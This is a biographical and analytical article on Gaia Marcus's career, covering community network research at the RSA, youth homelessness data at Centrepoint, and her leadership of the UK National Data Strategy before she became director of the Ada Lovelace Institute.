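# Gaia Marcus: career from charity research and UK data policy to director of the Ada Lovelace Institute

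## Education, career outline and research on social networks

Gaia Marcus has been director of the Ada Lovelace Institute since 2024. The institute is a British research body that aims to make data and artificial intelligence work for people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set it up in 2018 and funds it. Marcus studied history and human rights and spent most of her career in charities. She then held four posts in the UK civil service, including head of the National Data Strategy, the government's 2020 framework for the use of data.

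Nearly all of Marcus's jobs have involved both data and the people it describes. At the RSA, a London charity and think tank, she worked on how to measure the ties between neighbours. At Centrepoint, a charity for homeless young people, she worked on the problem of who gets counted. In government, she worked on how a state earns trust in its use of data. In a 2025 New Statesman interview, *The deployment of AI often outpaces our ability to govern it effectively*, Marcus said she most enjoys roles "that sit between technology and people", and named social network analyst at the RSA as her first "real job".

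The table lists her posts in order. Most dates are missing because her biographies at the Ada Lovelace Institute and at Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy list the posts without years. The June start in the last row comes from the Nuffield Foundation's *Gaia Marcus appointed as new Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

| Post or work | Organisation | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Research associate and online community manager | Space Makers Agency | Before the RSA |
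| Social network analyst; Senior Researcher by 2014 | RSA | There by 2011, still there in 2014 |
| Work on a national helpline and the Youth Homelessness Databank | Centrepoint | Not given |
| Data Strategy Lead | Parkinson's UK | Not given |
| Head of National Data Strategy | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Not given |
| Head of Engagement for Civil Service Reform | Cabinet Office | Not given |
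| Deputy Director, Strategy for the Integrated Data Service | Office for National Statistics | Not given |
| Deputy Director, Advanced Analytics and Local Capabilities | Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities | Not given |
| Director | Ada Lovelace Institute | From June 2024 |

### Degrees and the Space Makers Agency

Marcus has a first-class BA in History from University College London and an MA with distinction in Understanding and Securing Human Rights from the Institute of Commonwealth Studies, part of the University of London.

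Before joining the RSA, she worked for the Space Makers Agency, which looked for new uses for empty premises in cities. According to her profile on Edgeryders, an online community, she helped online networks produce projects offline and researched what people could do with vacant urban space. The agency's most notable project, according to the profile, was Brixton Village.

Brixton Village is an indoor market in south London, built in the 1930s. When the agency arrived in October 2009, after an introduction from Lambeth council, twenty of its shops were empty. The market manager could not remember a time in the previous ten years when there had been fewer than fifteen vacancies. The agency offered the shops rent-free for up to three months to community projects, artists and new local businesses. Vilain's case study of the project, *Brixton Village*, reports that more than 350 people came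 to the first event, 98 proposals arrived within a week and the agency chose 30 of them. Customers were slow to come, so the agency held weekly events to attract them. According to Space Makers' *Brixton Village*, long-term tenants had taken all twenty shops by the time the agency left at the end of October 2010.

That is the organiser's own account, though the number of let shops is easy enough to check. It does not include what Marcus did at the market. According to her profile, the project had its effect because it gave people a free "hub" for forming networks. Her research at the RSA also started from the idea that a place or an organisation can create ties between strangers, but there she had to measure this effect.

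### How Connected Communities worked

The Royal Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA) ran its Connected Communities research on wellbeing from 2010 to 2015 with the University of Central Lancashire and the London School of Economics. The Big Lottery Fund, which gives National Lottery proceeds to community causes, funded the work.

Morris and Gilchrist made the case for this work in its first paper, *Communities Connected*. They argued that public services tend to see a user as an individual with a set of problems, and so overlook the relatives, neighbours and acquaintances who might help. They also argued that some services make isolation worse. The coalition government wanted volunteers and local groups to take on more of the state's work, under the slogan "Big Society". Morris and Gilchrist were sympathetic to local action but pointed out that social networks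 are fragile and some people have far more useful ones than others. A policy that relies on networks without accounting for how people are connected can leave the worst-connected people worse off. They offered "no guarantees" that their approach would produce significant results. They thanked Marcus, as one of three members of the RSA team, for additions and comments, so she had joined the team by 2011.

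The work began with local volunteers, who trained as researchers and completed 2,840 door-to-door interviews in seven places. These were New Cross in London, Murton in County Durham, Tipton in the West Midlands, the L8 postcode area of Liverpool, Knowle West in Bristol, and one area each in Peterborough and West Sussex. The volunteers asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, whether they had someone they felt close to, and whether anyone would help around the house or pick something up from the shops. They also asked about places that people avoided, and asked them to name their contacts.

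Network analysis depends on the names that interviewees give. An ordinary survey produces one row of answers for each person, and nothing connects the rows. In social network analysis, each person, organisation or meeting place is a point, and the analyst draws a line each time an interviewee names one of them. The simplest measure is the number of lines, so a community centre that forty residents name scores forty and a neighbour whom two people name scores two. But a person with only two contacts can matter more than someone with many if they are the only link between two groups who would otherwise never hear of each other. Morris and Gilchrist expected the maps to identify the best-connected people in an area, the organisations that brought others together and the places where residents met.

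Maps of this kind are incomplete. If an interviewee names a friend whom no volunteer interviews, the map shows only the friend's connections that other people reported. Someone who never answers the door does not appear at all unless a neighbour mentions them, and such people may be among the loneliest in the area. The method is therefore better at finding well-connected people than isolated ones, whom the programme most wanted to help.

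The team then presented its findings at workshops, where residents could compare the map with their own knowledge of the area. The workshops led to projects that residents helped to design, and the researchers evaluated some of these as pilots. By starting with local evidence, the team deliberately reversed the usual practice, in which outsiders bring money, expertise and a solution they have already chosen.

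Marcus's part was in the middle of this sequence. *Community Capital*, the programme's final report for the RSA, credits her with data and network analysis and with leading the fieldwork alongside Manjit Bola, a senior lecturer in social work at Central Lancashire. She was one of seven contributors, so the report's conclusions and policy recommendations are the team's. She was also the RSA's internal advocate for using network analysis across its projects. In July 2012, after she had discussed social networks on stage with the economist Paul Ormerod, the RSA's chief executive called her a "rising star" in *Soft hierarchies hard communities*. This was praise from her employer, but it shows that the RSA was putting her forward as its voice on the subject.

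### Murton and the limits of a map

Volunteers completed 493 interviews in Murton, a village in County Durham, more than a sixth of the programme's total. Single parents in the village had far lower life satisfaction and mental wellbeing than other residents, while those in New Cross tended to be more satisfied with life than the average.

Marcus discussed the contrast in a 2014 essay for the RSA. A project partner who had moved from the Murton area to New Cross was not surprised by it. She said being a single parent in the village was hard and carried a stigma, whereas in New Cross it was fairly normal and there was plenty of support. Marcus's "hunch" was that people measure their lives against what they were led to expect and what those around them regard as normal. She gave other examples consistent with this. In Liverpool's L8, where unemployment stood at 40 percent, residents with A-levels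 or higher qualifications were less satisfied than those with fewer. In Tipton, unemployed people with higher qualifications fared much worse than unemployed people with none.

The hunch is plausible, and it would explain why a national average is a poor guide to who needs help on a given street. But the evidence for it is weaker than the neat contrast suggests. Single parents can only have been a fraction of the 493 people in Murton, and the essay gives no numbers for them. A team that compares many groups across seven places will also find some surprising differences by chance. The project partner may have been well placed to explain the result, but hers was one person's explanation, and it came after the result.

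In Murton, single parents with more social and community connections had higher life satisfaction. This finding had practical consequences because it identified a group of people and something a project could change. The next step was to find a venue, but residents rejected the place that had the most connections on the village's network map.

The map scores a venue by how many people name it, which doesn't show whether a particular group would feel welcome there. A place that is popular with most of a village can still be wrong for the people a project is meant for. Without the workshop, the researchers would have ended up with a poor location even though their calculation was sound. This is the best argument for the slow and expensive part of the method, since an analyst working from the data alone would have had no reason to doubt the result.

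It is harder to establish whether projects of this kind work. *Community Capital* reports that social connectedness is more strongly associated with wellbeing than long-term illness, unemployment or single parenthood are. But the doorstep survey measured each person at only one point in time. Friends may make people happier, happier people may find it easier to make friends, and good health may help with both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to return to the same people after something has changed, and the programme followed up very few of them.

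The RSA argued that investment in relationships produces four "dividends": better wellbeing, more active citizens, benefits that spread to a person's family and friends, and savings from better health and employment. Its press release, *Support people's social relationships to cut health and welfare costs*, cited a pilot in which use of certain health services fell by up to 34 percent. That figure is the largest fall among selected services in a single pilot, so it justifies a bigger trial but is a weak basis for a budget. The report describes the effects of strengthening networks as "locally specific, unpredictable and non-linear", and the press release opens with the report's warning that ministers cannot assume communities will flourish unaided once the state withdraws.

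### Social Mirror

Marcus founded and led Social Mirror, a pilot that was an early attempt at social prescribing, in which patients are referred to a local group or activity in place of medical treatment. The RSA built it with Knowle West Media Centre, a Bristol arts and technology charity, after interviews with more than 350 people in the area about their social networks. It went into use at the William Budd Health Centre in February 2013, according to the media centre, with support from the Nominet Trust, a funder of socially useful technology.

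Patients at the health centre filled in a short questionnaire on a tablet. The app used their answers to assess whether they would benefit from more social contact and, if so, suggested a nearby activity, such as a coffee morning, a sports class or a local history club. Marcus argued for putting this in a doctor's surgery because loneliness endangers health. KWMC quotes her as saying that long periods of loneliness "can kill you".

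Marcus (2014) wrote in a January blog post, *Creative connecting the magic bullet*, that people often need "a push, a spark, a catalyst" before they will go out and join something. The trial was still under way at the time. She quoted a participant who had felt like a recluse after retiring and had stayed in the flat three days a week. Through Social Mirror, this person found walking groups, lost a stone and stopped drinking.

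The results for the whole group were more modest. *Community Capital* covers 150 users, half the 300 that the media centre had hoped to reach. About 20 of the 150 (13 percent) went to a group that the app had prescribed. This was partly because the app judged that most users needed no prescription. They were patients who happened to be at a health centre, and many already had enough company. The 13 percent therefore understates how often a prescription succeeded, but it is a fair measure of the share of users the pilot got to attend a group.

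In the same report, 77 percent of users reported a benefit, but the figure is worded in two different ways, so it is somewhat unclear what they were agreeing to. If it is a share of all 150 users, it comes to about 115 people, nearly six times the number who went to a prescribed group. Most of them must then have gained something other than new company. They may have gained local knowledge. In Marcus's 2014 essay, 62 percent of users felt they knew more about what was going on locally, while 32 percent felt more a part of the community. An app that tells people what is on nearby could easily increase their local knowledge without doing much for loneliness.

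All these figures are self-reported, and people tend to speak well of a free service when its organisers ask. Marcus notes that nobody reported a negative effect. She mentions no comparison group of similar patients who did not use the app. Without one, it is unclear how much the app helped, because some patients might have felt better informed or joined a walking group in the same twelve months anyway. The pilot did show that patients would answer questions about their social lives on a tablet in a surgery, and that a few would act on the result.

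### The five rules

In the same essay, Marcus drew on several years of surveys to offer five rules for people who do community work. She wrote that social networks had gone from an obscure topic to a buzzword, but that there was still no account of how a project that builds them is supposed to produce its results.

Marcus's first point is that people do better when they are connected. People with nobody they felt close to tended to find their lives less meaningful, and those without practical help tended to be less satisfied. Better-off people could also lack connections. A pastor in New Cross told the team that he worried about middle-class newcomers who worked in central London and had family elsewhere, because they knew nobody nearby when they lost a job or had a crisis. Marcus was also a trustee of Talk to Me London, a project to get Londoners talking to one another, and defended it against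 mockery.

The second rule is that vulnerability depends on a person's stage of life and on where they live. It is based on the comparisons between Murton, New Cross, Liverpool and Tipton. The third is that people benefit from feeling part of something larger than themselves. For this rule she drew on separate RSA research in Blackburn, where residents who felt part of a community were also more satisfied with their health and their area.

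Her fifth rule is "Barriers are bad." Residents who avoided certain places, or who felt that something kept them out of local life, had lower wellbeing. She advised taking complaints seriously, even about litter, a bad bus service or an annoying neighbour, because an outsider is badly placed to judge which obstacles are trivial.

The fourth rule, that everyone needs a voice and the means to act, bears most on her later work. Residents who were known locally, or who could reach people in authority, tended to be better off, but she warned that "Consultation without action can damage both the wellbeing and local trust of residents." On this view, a public body that asks for opinions and then does nothing makes matters worse than if it had never asked, because people learn that their effort was wasted.

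Alongside this warning, she reported a survey result that people who had links to local power holders but no social support had lower life satisfaction in every area. She concluded that knowing a councillor is of little use to someone without friends or family to help them benefit from the connection. That finding concerns who people know, however, and the survey did not follow residents through a consultation to see what happened to their trust when nothing came of it. Her warning is a reasonable extension of the data, and a later study could have tested it.

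## Counting homeless young people, and data work at Parkinson's UK

At Centrepoint, Marcus managed the Youth Homelessness Databank, a public collection of data on young people who ask UK councils for help with homelessness. Official figures left out most of these young people. Her earlier surveys for the RSA had also missed people, but because they did not answer the door.

The reason was that, until April 2018, the law required councils in England to house a homeless person only if they passed three tests. They had to be eligible, which ruled out some migrants, be homeless through no fault of their own, and be in "priority need", a category that included under-18s, pregnant women, parents with dependent children and people with severe health problems. The government published the number of young people who passed all three, whom the law called "statutorily homeless". In 2016/17 there were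 12,940 of them in England, according to Centrepoint's *More than a number*. A healthy 20-year-old whose parents had thrown him out would usually fail the third test and not appear in the figure.

The definition makes a large difference. Scotland abolished the priority need test at the end of 2012, and in 2016/17 its councils owed housing to 92 percent of the young people who applied. The share was 13 percent in the English councils with usable records.

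### Building the databank

Google funded the project through its Impact Challenge 2014, a competition for charities with ideas for using technology. Centrepoint was one of four main winners and received £500,000 and mentoring. Civil Society's *Centrepoint and RNIB among Google charity tech competition winners* (2014) describes the winning idea as an app to help young people move from hostels into independent living. Google listed a wider plan that comprised a database with predictive analysis, a regular national survey, and an app for keeping in touch with people who had left homelessness. Centrepoint hoped to improve the lives of all of the UK's roughly 80,000 homeless young people within three years. Marcus worked on the database, which was difficult to fill.

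For England, Centrepoint had to ask each council for its numbers. From 2014 it did so under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request information that a public body holds. Wolverhampton Council's *Response to Request for Information* (2015) shows what such a request could produce. It does not name the requester, but the questions closely resemble Centrepoint's.

Wolverhampton recorded that 884 people aged 16 to 24 had asked for help in 2014/15. On its sheet for 18- to 24-year-olds, it listed 325 assessments and 75 people it had a duty to house. It could not split the 884 by age, so it entered the same number on the sheet for 16- and 17-year-olds. Adding the two sheets together would have given a total of 1,768, counting everyone twice. The council also had no age breakdown for those it had helped to avoid homelessness. It declined several questions about children's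 services because checking files by hand would have taken staff longer than the 18 hours the rules allow.

The UK had more than 400 councils, and each kept its records in its own way. *Designing the UK's first centralised source of youth homelessness data* describes how Torchbox, a web agency, built the public site. Torchbox started from research that Marcus's team had already done with likely users, then designed a data model that could hold figures both from councils that separated 16- and 17-year-olds from 18- to 24-year-olds and from councils that grouped them together. It tested mock-ups and added a simple way for councils to upload data and a tool for comparing two areas.

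The site, yhdatabank.com, opened in 2015 as open data, which anyone may use and share. Marcus said that policy on youth homelessness was "made in the dark", without agreement on how many young people were homeless. The comparison tool could mislead because some councils kept no record of how many young people had asked for help, so they gave Centrepoint the number they had assessed. A council that logged every enquiry would therefore look worse than a neighbour that logged only formal cases.

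### The argument for an official count

Centrepoint's first large estimate, published in October 2015, was that 136,000 young people in England and Wales had asked for help in a year, of whom councils had classed only 16,000 as statutorily homeless. In *Councils struggling to cope with extent of youth homelessness warns report*, Sharman (2015) quoted Marcus, then databank manager, as saying that councils were doing more than the law required but that too little money from central government had left them "with their hands tied".

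She developed the point about money in *To combat homelessness, we need to count the hidden homeless too* (Marcus, 2017), an article published in The Independent on 10 February 2017. Parliament was considering the Homelessness Reduction Bill, which would give councils in England duties towards many more people. Marcus argued that the bill would work only if councils had enough money, and that how much they needed depended on who counted as homeless. She described three young people who would not appear in official statistics. Sarah had been sleeping on sofas since her parents threw her out at 16. Council staff had turned Steve, 21, away because he had no children, and he had made no formal application. Jack, 16, was sleeping in a park because his mother felt it was unsafe to have him at home with his younger siblings.

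She then compared the 26,000 young people who were officially homeless across the UK in the previous year with the estimated 150,000 who had asked their council for help. A chancellor using the first figure would fund support for 26,000 people, which would meet demand under the legal definition, but councils would ask for enough to help 150,000. Marcus thought neither would be entirely wrong, since they were counting different groups. She concluded that nobody knew how many young people needed help, and that finding out "shouldn't fall to a charity".

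The link between the count and the budget is sound, and Centrepoint later quantified it. *Making homeless young people count* (Webster and Wairumbi, 2018) used the government's estimates of £44 for an assessment and £530 for a case in which a council tries to prevent or end someone's homelessness. It found that 56 percent of the councils with usable data had received too little to assess and help every young person who asked. Those councils had £5.4 million and needed £15.9 million, and the money was also meant to cover all other age groups. The official figures alone were not enough to calculate this.

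Marcus was less careful about the young people whom councils did not record as helped. She wrote that at least a third of those who asked were "turned away with no help at all". The figure came from 260 English councils, which recorded some kind of help for 67 percent of the young people who approached them in 2015/16. In The Independent's *Up to a third of homeless young people turned away*, Centrepoint's head of public affairs, Paul Noblet, said of the others: "We just don't know what happens to them." Some may have received help that the councils did not record.

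Her examples also show that the databank missed many of the hidden homeless. Sarah is not counted in the 26,000, and she is counted in the 150,000 only if she went to her council. Jack could easily be missing too. Some councils later gave Centrepoint no figures for 16- and 17-year-olds because the request had gone to the housing department, while children's services dealt with that age group. Steve is the only one of her examples whom the databank clearly adds to the count, provided that someone logged his visit.

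### Was 150,000 right?

Centrepoint's next estimate, announced in May 2018, was that about 86,000 young people had asked for help in 2016/17, over 40 percent fewer than the figure Marcus had used. The research officer Hannah Webster conducted the study, according to The Big Issue's *Councils are failing thousands of young people on the verge of homelessness*.

Demand had hardly changed between the two years. Ninety English councils gave usable answers three years running, and their combined totals were 18,583, 18,990 and 18,589. The total fell by 2 percent between the second and third years. Coverage does not explain the gap either, since both estimates were for the whole UK and a similar number of English councils replied, 260 for the first and 252 for the second.

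The remaining explanation is the method, including how strictly Centrepoint checked the replies. For 2016/17, 218 councils gave the number of young people who had asked for help. Centrepoint estimated the rest with a statistical model that used house prices relative to earnings, the share of children in low-income families and the number of people starting apprenticeships. The model accounted for 48 percent of the variation between councils, so its estimates are rough. The total for England was 66,500, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland added about 19,500. Neither Marcus nor The Independent explained how Centrepoint had estimated 150,000 from 260 replies.

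The figure of 150,000 seems too high. The ninety councils averaged 211 young people each in 2015/16, and at that rate all 326 English councils would have had about 69,000. For the UK total to reach 150,000, the other 236 councils would have had to average about 470, assuming that the other three nations had similar numbers in both years. Those councils may have included more big cities, but the difference is very large. Double counting of the kind that Wolverhampton's two sheets made possible could inflate a total in this way, though there is no evidence that Centrepoint made that mistake.

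The 86,000 figure, however, was too low. Webster and Wairumbi estimated 103,000 for 2017/18 and attributed the increase to broader data and better checks. Among the 175 councils they could compare, the number had fallen by 2 percent. Applying that fall backwards from their estimate gives roughly 105,000 for 2016/17, so the figure in Marcus's article was perhaps 40 percent too high. Her argument still holds, because 105,000 is four times the official 26,000.

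### The databank after 2017

Centrepoint still runs the databank and now describes it as an annual report. The table gives its main estimates of how many young people asked for help, including one from Centrepoint's *Caught by the Act*, which covers the first year of the new law.

| Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 150,000 | The Independent |
| 2016/17 | 86,000 | Centrepoint |
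| 2017/18 | 103,000 | Webster and Wairumbi |
| 2018/19 | 110,000 | Centrepoint |
| 2020/21 | Almost 122,000 | Centrepoint |
| 2021/22 | 129,000 | Centrepoint |

*Databank 2025* (Kang, 2026) gives the newest figure, 123,934 for 2024–25, or one in 60 young people. That is 6 percent more than a year earlier, but some of the rise may come from Kang's new method of filling gaps in the English data.

The longer trend warrants even more caution. Centrepoint announced a fifth consecutive annual increase with its 2020/21 estimate, but its own like-for-like comparisons for England had shown small falls in the first two of those years.

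The government has partly done what Marcus asked. The Homelessness Reduction Act, in force since April 2018, requires councils in England to assess anyone who may be homeless or at risk of it, and to try to prevent or end the homelessness of those who are eligible, whether or not they are in priority need. Councils also send the housing ministry a record of each case, and the ministry publishes the ages of the people owed this help. Kang reports that 3,570 young people evicted from Home Office accommodation made up 6 percent of the young people owed help in 2024–25, which implies a total of around 60,000. Official figures now cover more than half of the young people who ask for help in England, up from about one in seven in 2017/18.

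The ministry does not publish how many young people ask English councils for help, so those who are never assessed are still missing from the official figures. England therefore still has no official count of the kind Marcus wanted. Kang estimates that 107,585 young people approached English councils in 2024–25 and that 37,401 of them, more than a third, were not assessed. Scotland publishes applications by age, Wales counts people from the assessment stage, and Northern Ireland releases its figure for young people on request. Centrepoint requested data from 296 English councils for the latest report, and 83 percent provided at least some of it.

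### The Centrepoint Helpline

On 13 February 2017, three days after Marcus's article appeared, Centrepoint launched a national helpline funded by a Christmas appeal in The Independent. In a YouGov poll that the charity analysed, 41 percent of young people said they would not know where to go for help if they faced homelessness.

The Centre for Science and Policy's *Gaia Marcus* says Marcus "delivered" the Helpline, which it calls the first national advice service for young people who are homeless or at risk. "Delivered" could mean anything from planning the service to running it. Lusher (2017) interviewed Nick Connolly as the Helpline's lead in *How the Homeless Helpline will have the power to radically reshape youth homelessness strategy*, so Marcus was not the only person responsible for it.

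Connolly hoped that calls would show where in the country need was greatest. Callers could include people who had never approached a council and so were missing from the databank. But the number of calls from a town also depends on how many people there have heard of the service, so calls are a poor substitute for a count. They are more useful for learning what happens to people who do approach a council. Helpline staff told Kang that some councils demanded an eviction letter from a young person's parents before carrying out an assessment.

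Centrepoint designed the helpline for 6,000 phone and email contacts a year. By late 2025 it had helped 50,000 young people (Brocklehurst, 2026, *Happy 9th Birthday, Centrepoint Helpline!*). That is a little under 6,000 people a year.

### Data Strategy Lead at Parkinson's UK

Marcus then became Data Strategy Lead at Parkinson's UK, which funds research into Parkinson's disease and supports people with it. She held the post at some point between February 2017 and the end of April 2019. By then she was meeting Cambridge academics about the National Data Strategy, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Gaia Marcus*.

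According to her biography, she produced a roadmap to help the charity pursue a cure and better services while improving its "data maturity, skills and culture". Data maturity is how well an organisation's systems, skills and habits let it use its data. Wolverhampton's reply is an example of low maturity, since the council had much of the information on file but would have needed days to extract it. A data maturity roadmap typically compares an organisation's current abilities with those it needs, then sets the order in which to make changes. The order matters because training staff to analyse records achieves little if they cannot access the records.

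In Computer Weekly's 2018 *CIO interview*, Julie Dodd, director of digital transformation and communication at Parkinson's UK, described data stuck in separate departments. That March the charity had introduced a data warehouse, a central store for these records. One early use was to recognise existing donors, whom the charity had tended to treat as strangers each time they got in touch. The charity was also training staff in data science, including people in human resources and services. Dodd wanted its advice services to reach twice as many people with the same number of staff, and said there was "still a long way to go".

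Dodd did not mention Marcus, and other people were working on the same problems. DataIQ interviewed Amanda Davis, the charity's head of data architecture, about its data strategy, a new system for managing contacts with supporters, and data maturity. Marcus's biography mentions the roadmap but gives no results, and her later biography at the Ada Lovelace Institute only lists the charity as a former employer. It is therefore unclear which of the changes began with her, or whether the charity followed her plan after she left.

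## Leading the National Data Strategy at DCMS

After planning how a charity should use its data, Marcus led a team planning a data strategy for the whole country. On 13 June 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, asked the Digital Secretary, Matt Hancock, for a strategy to "unlock the power of data" in government and the economy while building public confidence in its use. Hancock's ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), announced the request in a press release, *Huge boost to UK's data capability*. The two aims can conflict, because sharing personal data more freely lets organisations find more uses for it but also gives people more reason to worry about where it goes.

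According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Marcus was responsible for delivering the strategy. As a civil servant, she could gather evidence, draft and advise, but ministers decided what the government would commit to. Jeremy Wright was Digital Secretary in July 2019, but Oliver Dowden held the post by September 2020, when DCMS published the strategy.

Marcus's biographies give no dates for the post. She held it by October 2018, when she spoke at a conference that UKAuthority's *Taking steps towards Data4Good* (2018) describes, so she had already left Parkinson's UK. She still held it in October 2020. The draft agenda for a March 2021 conference, Westminster eForum's *Next steps for the National Data Strategy* (2021), lists Phil Earl, a deputy director, as speaking for DCMS. Marcus may have left the post by then, or DCMS may have sent Earl while she still held it.

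Her team was small. In June 2019, DCMS had seven policymakers working on the government's use of data, according to *DCMS seeks £67k data policy head* (Trendall, 2019). An undated ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* gives a team of 13 and £349,000 for the strategy, its research and the consultation, which is too little to have covered salaries as well. There was no budget for carrying out the strategy, but ministers intended to review this once they had agreed the strategy.

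### Gathering the evidence

Four months after the commission, the scope of the strategy was still undecided. In *National Data Strategy*, her DCMS slides for the October 2018 conference, Marcus promised to work in the open and share ideas as they developed. She showed about a dozen other bodies that had a say in data policy, from the Home Office to the tax authority, and asked what her team's remit should be "beyond the walls of government".

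In May 2019 she spent three days in Cambridge on a policy fellowship, with a list of questions for academics. One was how to consult people on a subject they would first have to learn about. She hoped to borrow from Brazil's two-phase public consultation on an Internet Bill of Rights.

DCMS also planned two phases. The first began on 10 June 2019 with DCMS's *National Data Strategy open call for evidence* (2019), which contained 54 questions under six provisional objectives. The first objective was that people should be able to trust how others use data. Ten questions dealt with trust, including how an organisation can show that it is trustworthy and whether some groups worry more than others.

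DCMS's *Call for evidence and roundtable engagement summaries* (2020) reports that 105 responses had arrived by the deadline five weeks later, two-thirds of them from businesses. DCMS had meant to concentrate on academics, civil society, small firms and the wider public sector, and had also invited the public to respond. But its long list of technical questions suited organisations that employ people to answer them. The responses were therefore better evidence of what businesses wanted than of what the public would trust. Even among businesses there were gaps, and manufacturing did not feature at all. Respondents disagreed about what counts as a data skill, and DCMS concluded that many of the wider questions probably had no "right" answer.

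That summer the government also held 22 roundtables, 19 with outside guests and three internal. Nine of the 19 were outside London, in cities including Belfast and Newcastle. In the strategy, DCMS counted 20 roundtables and workshops with more than 250 organisations. The guests came from companies, charities, universities and public bodies, and no session was for the general public. Guests complained of weak leadership, poor and incompatible data, old software and a shortage of skills. They also said that fear of privacy problems left datasets "closed by default". Officials then discussed the strategy's aims with over 200 civil servants.

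The second phase was late. DCMS had planned a full consultation for autumn 2019 and a final strategy in 2020. After a change of prime minister, a general election and the start of the pandemic, it published a "framework" strategy for consultation on 9 September 2020.

### Four pillars and five missions

DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (2020) has four pillars, which are the conditions for using data well:

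- **Foundations:** data is accurate enough for its purpose and in standard formats, on modern systems where others can find and reuse it.
- **Skills:** people can learn to work with data at school and throughout their lives.
- **Availability:** data can reach the organisations that need it, with suitable protection.
- **Responsibility:** organisations use data in ways that are lawful, secure, fair, ethical, sustainable and accountable.

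The five missions are the government's priorities for action:

1. Unlock the value of data across the economy.
2. Secure data rules that support growth and that people trust.
3. Transform the government's own use of data to improve public services.
4. Protect the infrastructure that data relies on, such as data centres.
5. Champion the flow of data between countries.

Each mission depends on several pillars. The third mission, for example, needs good foundations. If all councils recorded ages in the same bands, which they had not done for the Youth Homelessness Databank, a ministry could add up their figures.

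DCMS assigned more than 60 actions to named parts of government. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, called this "a good first step" but found some actions vague. It also asked DCMS to describe what the country would look like if the strategy succeeded.

### The case for sharing data

Marcus spoke about the strategy at a Westminster eForum conference in March 2020, six months before its publication, and at UKAuthority's online Data4Good event that October. UKAuthority's *National data strategy positions the UK as a global champion of data* took its headline from her October talk.

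Her slides for that talk, DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (2020), gave the strategy four purposes: an international ambition, a framework for policy, a commitment to action and a "narrative". The narrative was that everyone can benefit from responsible use of data and that "withholding data can negatively impact society". The strategy's executive summary uses nearly the same words. In the foreword, Dowden wrote that the government saw data as an opportunity to embrace, where others might see a threat. The slides are therefore better evidence of the government's position than of Marcus's own views.

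The claim about withholding data is true as worded. DCMS cited a trial of coronavirus treatments that followed 12,000 patients through their electronic health records. Within 100 days, researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Officials also shared data to send more than four million support packages to people at high risk from the virus.

But sharing can also reduce how much data a government has. In 2020 officials shared data from the coronavirus test and trace service with the police. People who expect the police to learn about a positive test have a reason to avoid testing, and health officials lose information when they do. So a government that wants more data in the long run may have to refuse some uses of it.

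The 5Rights Foundation's *UK National Data Strategy does not do enough to protect people's rights* argued that DCMS had put the availability of data ahead of ethics, user protection and trust. This is a little unfair, because DCMS warned in the strategy that misuse could harm people and that mistrust could overshadow the benefits. But the emphasis had changed since the call for evidence, where trust was the first of six objectives. In the strategy, trust shared a mission with growth, and responsibility was the last of the four pillars. The order of a list is weak evidence, but Dowden's foreword suggests the same shift.

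In 2025, when she no longer spoke for ministers, Marcus told the New Statesman that AI in the public sector needs "trust and legitimacy", and that listening to the public is the only way to make it work for everyone. She also said that the underlying data often "just isn't good enough", the problem the strategy's foundations pillar was meant to solve.

### Leadership and "plumbing"

In July 2019, during the call for evidence, civil society organisations wrote an open letter to Jeremy Wright, Marcus, and the deputy director for data strategy, policy and ethics, Erika Lewis, according to Computer Weekly's *Government must 'stop choosing ignorance' around data*. The signatories included the heads of the Open Data Institute, the Royal Statistical Society and the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

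The letter, reproduced in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Joint letter from civil society groups*, called for leadership "from the very top", meaning the prime minister and the two most senior civil servants. The signatories asked the government to earn the public's trust by debating the use of citizens' data "in public, with the public", and to "fix the plumbing", which included giving things unique open identifiers. If every property has its own number, for instance, a council can match its housing records to its tax records even when staff have typed the address differently.

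Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, made a similar complaint about leadership later that year. ITPro's *Government data strategy 'fragmented and rudderless'* reports that DCMS was in charge of data policy and the Government Digital Service, then part of the Cabinet Office, of standards. Few senior officials attended the board meant to oversee both. MPs found that departments had grown used to working around disorganised data, and that some old systems made data expensive or impossible to extract.

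The government accepted much of this. In July 2020 it moved responsibility for its own use of data from DCMS back to the Cabinet Office, which had held it until 2018. DCMS's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* said that a Government Chief Data Officer should lead the work "from the centre". The government also set up a Data Standards Authority to get public bodies to record and share data in the same way.

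The Tony Blair Institute's *DCMS National Data Strategy* (2021) welcomed these steps but doubted they were enough. DCMS was still responsible for the strategy and the Government Digital Service for the standards, while the Office for National Statistics was recruiting a director for a planned platform to join up government data. The chief data post had been empty since 2017. The new authority seemed unable to enforce its standards, and the promise to deal with old IT systems came without a plan.

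The institute also cited a National Audit Office finding that departments struggle to justify the cost of cleaning up their data because the benefit often goes to another department. A central budget could have solved this, but the strategy had no money for implementation when ministers answered the question in Parliament. Marcus could describe these problems in a draft, but she had no power to reorganise departments or fund the data clean-up.

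### Too many subjects

The Tony Blair Institute's main objection was that data is too varied a subject for one national strategy. A strategy that covers both access to companies' data and the carbon emissions of data centres risks being shallow on both. The strategy's breadth also hid conflicts between its aims. For example, the government wanted the European Union to recognise British data protection as adequate while it explored departing from EU rules.

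The institute would have begun with the public sector. One of its proposals, which the strategy left out, was to publish a free list of every address in the UK. Denmark had spent €2 million on a similar dataset and gained €62 million in direct financial benefits between 2005 and 2009.

Other critics, the signatories of the 2019 letter, had insisted that the strategy "must go beyond public services", and May's original commission covered the economy as well as government. Marcus's team could not easily have written the narrower document that the institute wanted. But the institute was right that the breadth was a practical problem, because thirteen people were covering subjects that belonged to most of Whitehall, and every extra subject left less time to work out how to do any of it.

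### Privacy and public trust

medConfidential went through the strategy almost line by line in November 2020. It objected to the phrase the government's "own data", because much of that data is personal information that citizens handed over for a particular purpose. It asked which barriers to sharing DCMS considered necessary, since ministers complained only of unnecessary ones. It also wanted Parliament to put some uses of data off limits by law, on the grounds that a promise not to do something "for now" earns little trust.

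It also argued that citizens can't switch governments the way dissatisfied customers can switch suppliers. Marcus made much the same argument in 2025, when she said that people hold public services to a higher standard because they can't easily opt out of them.

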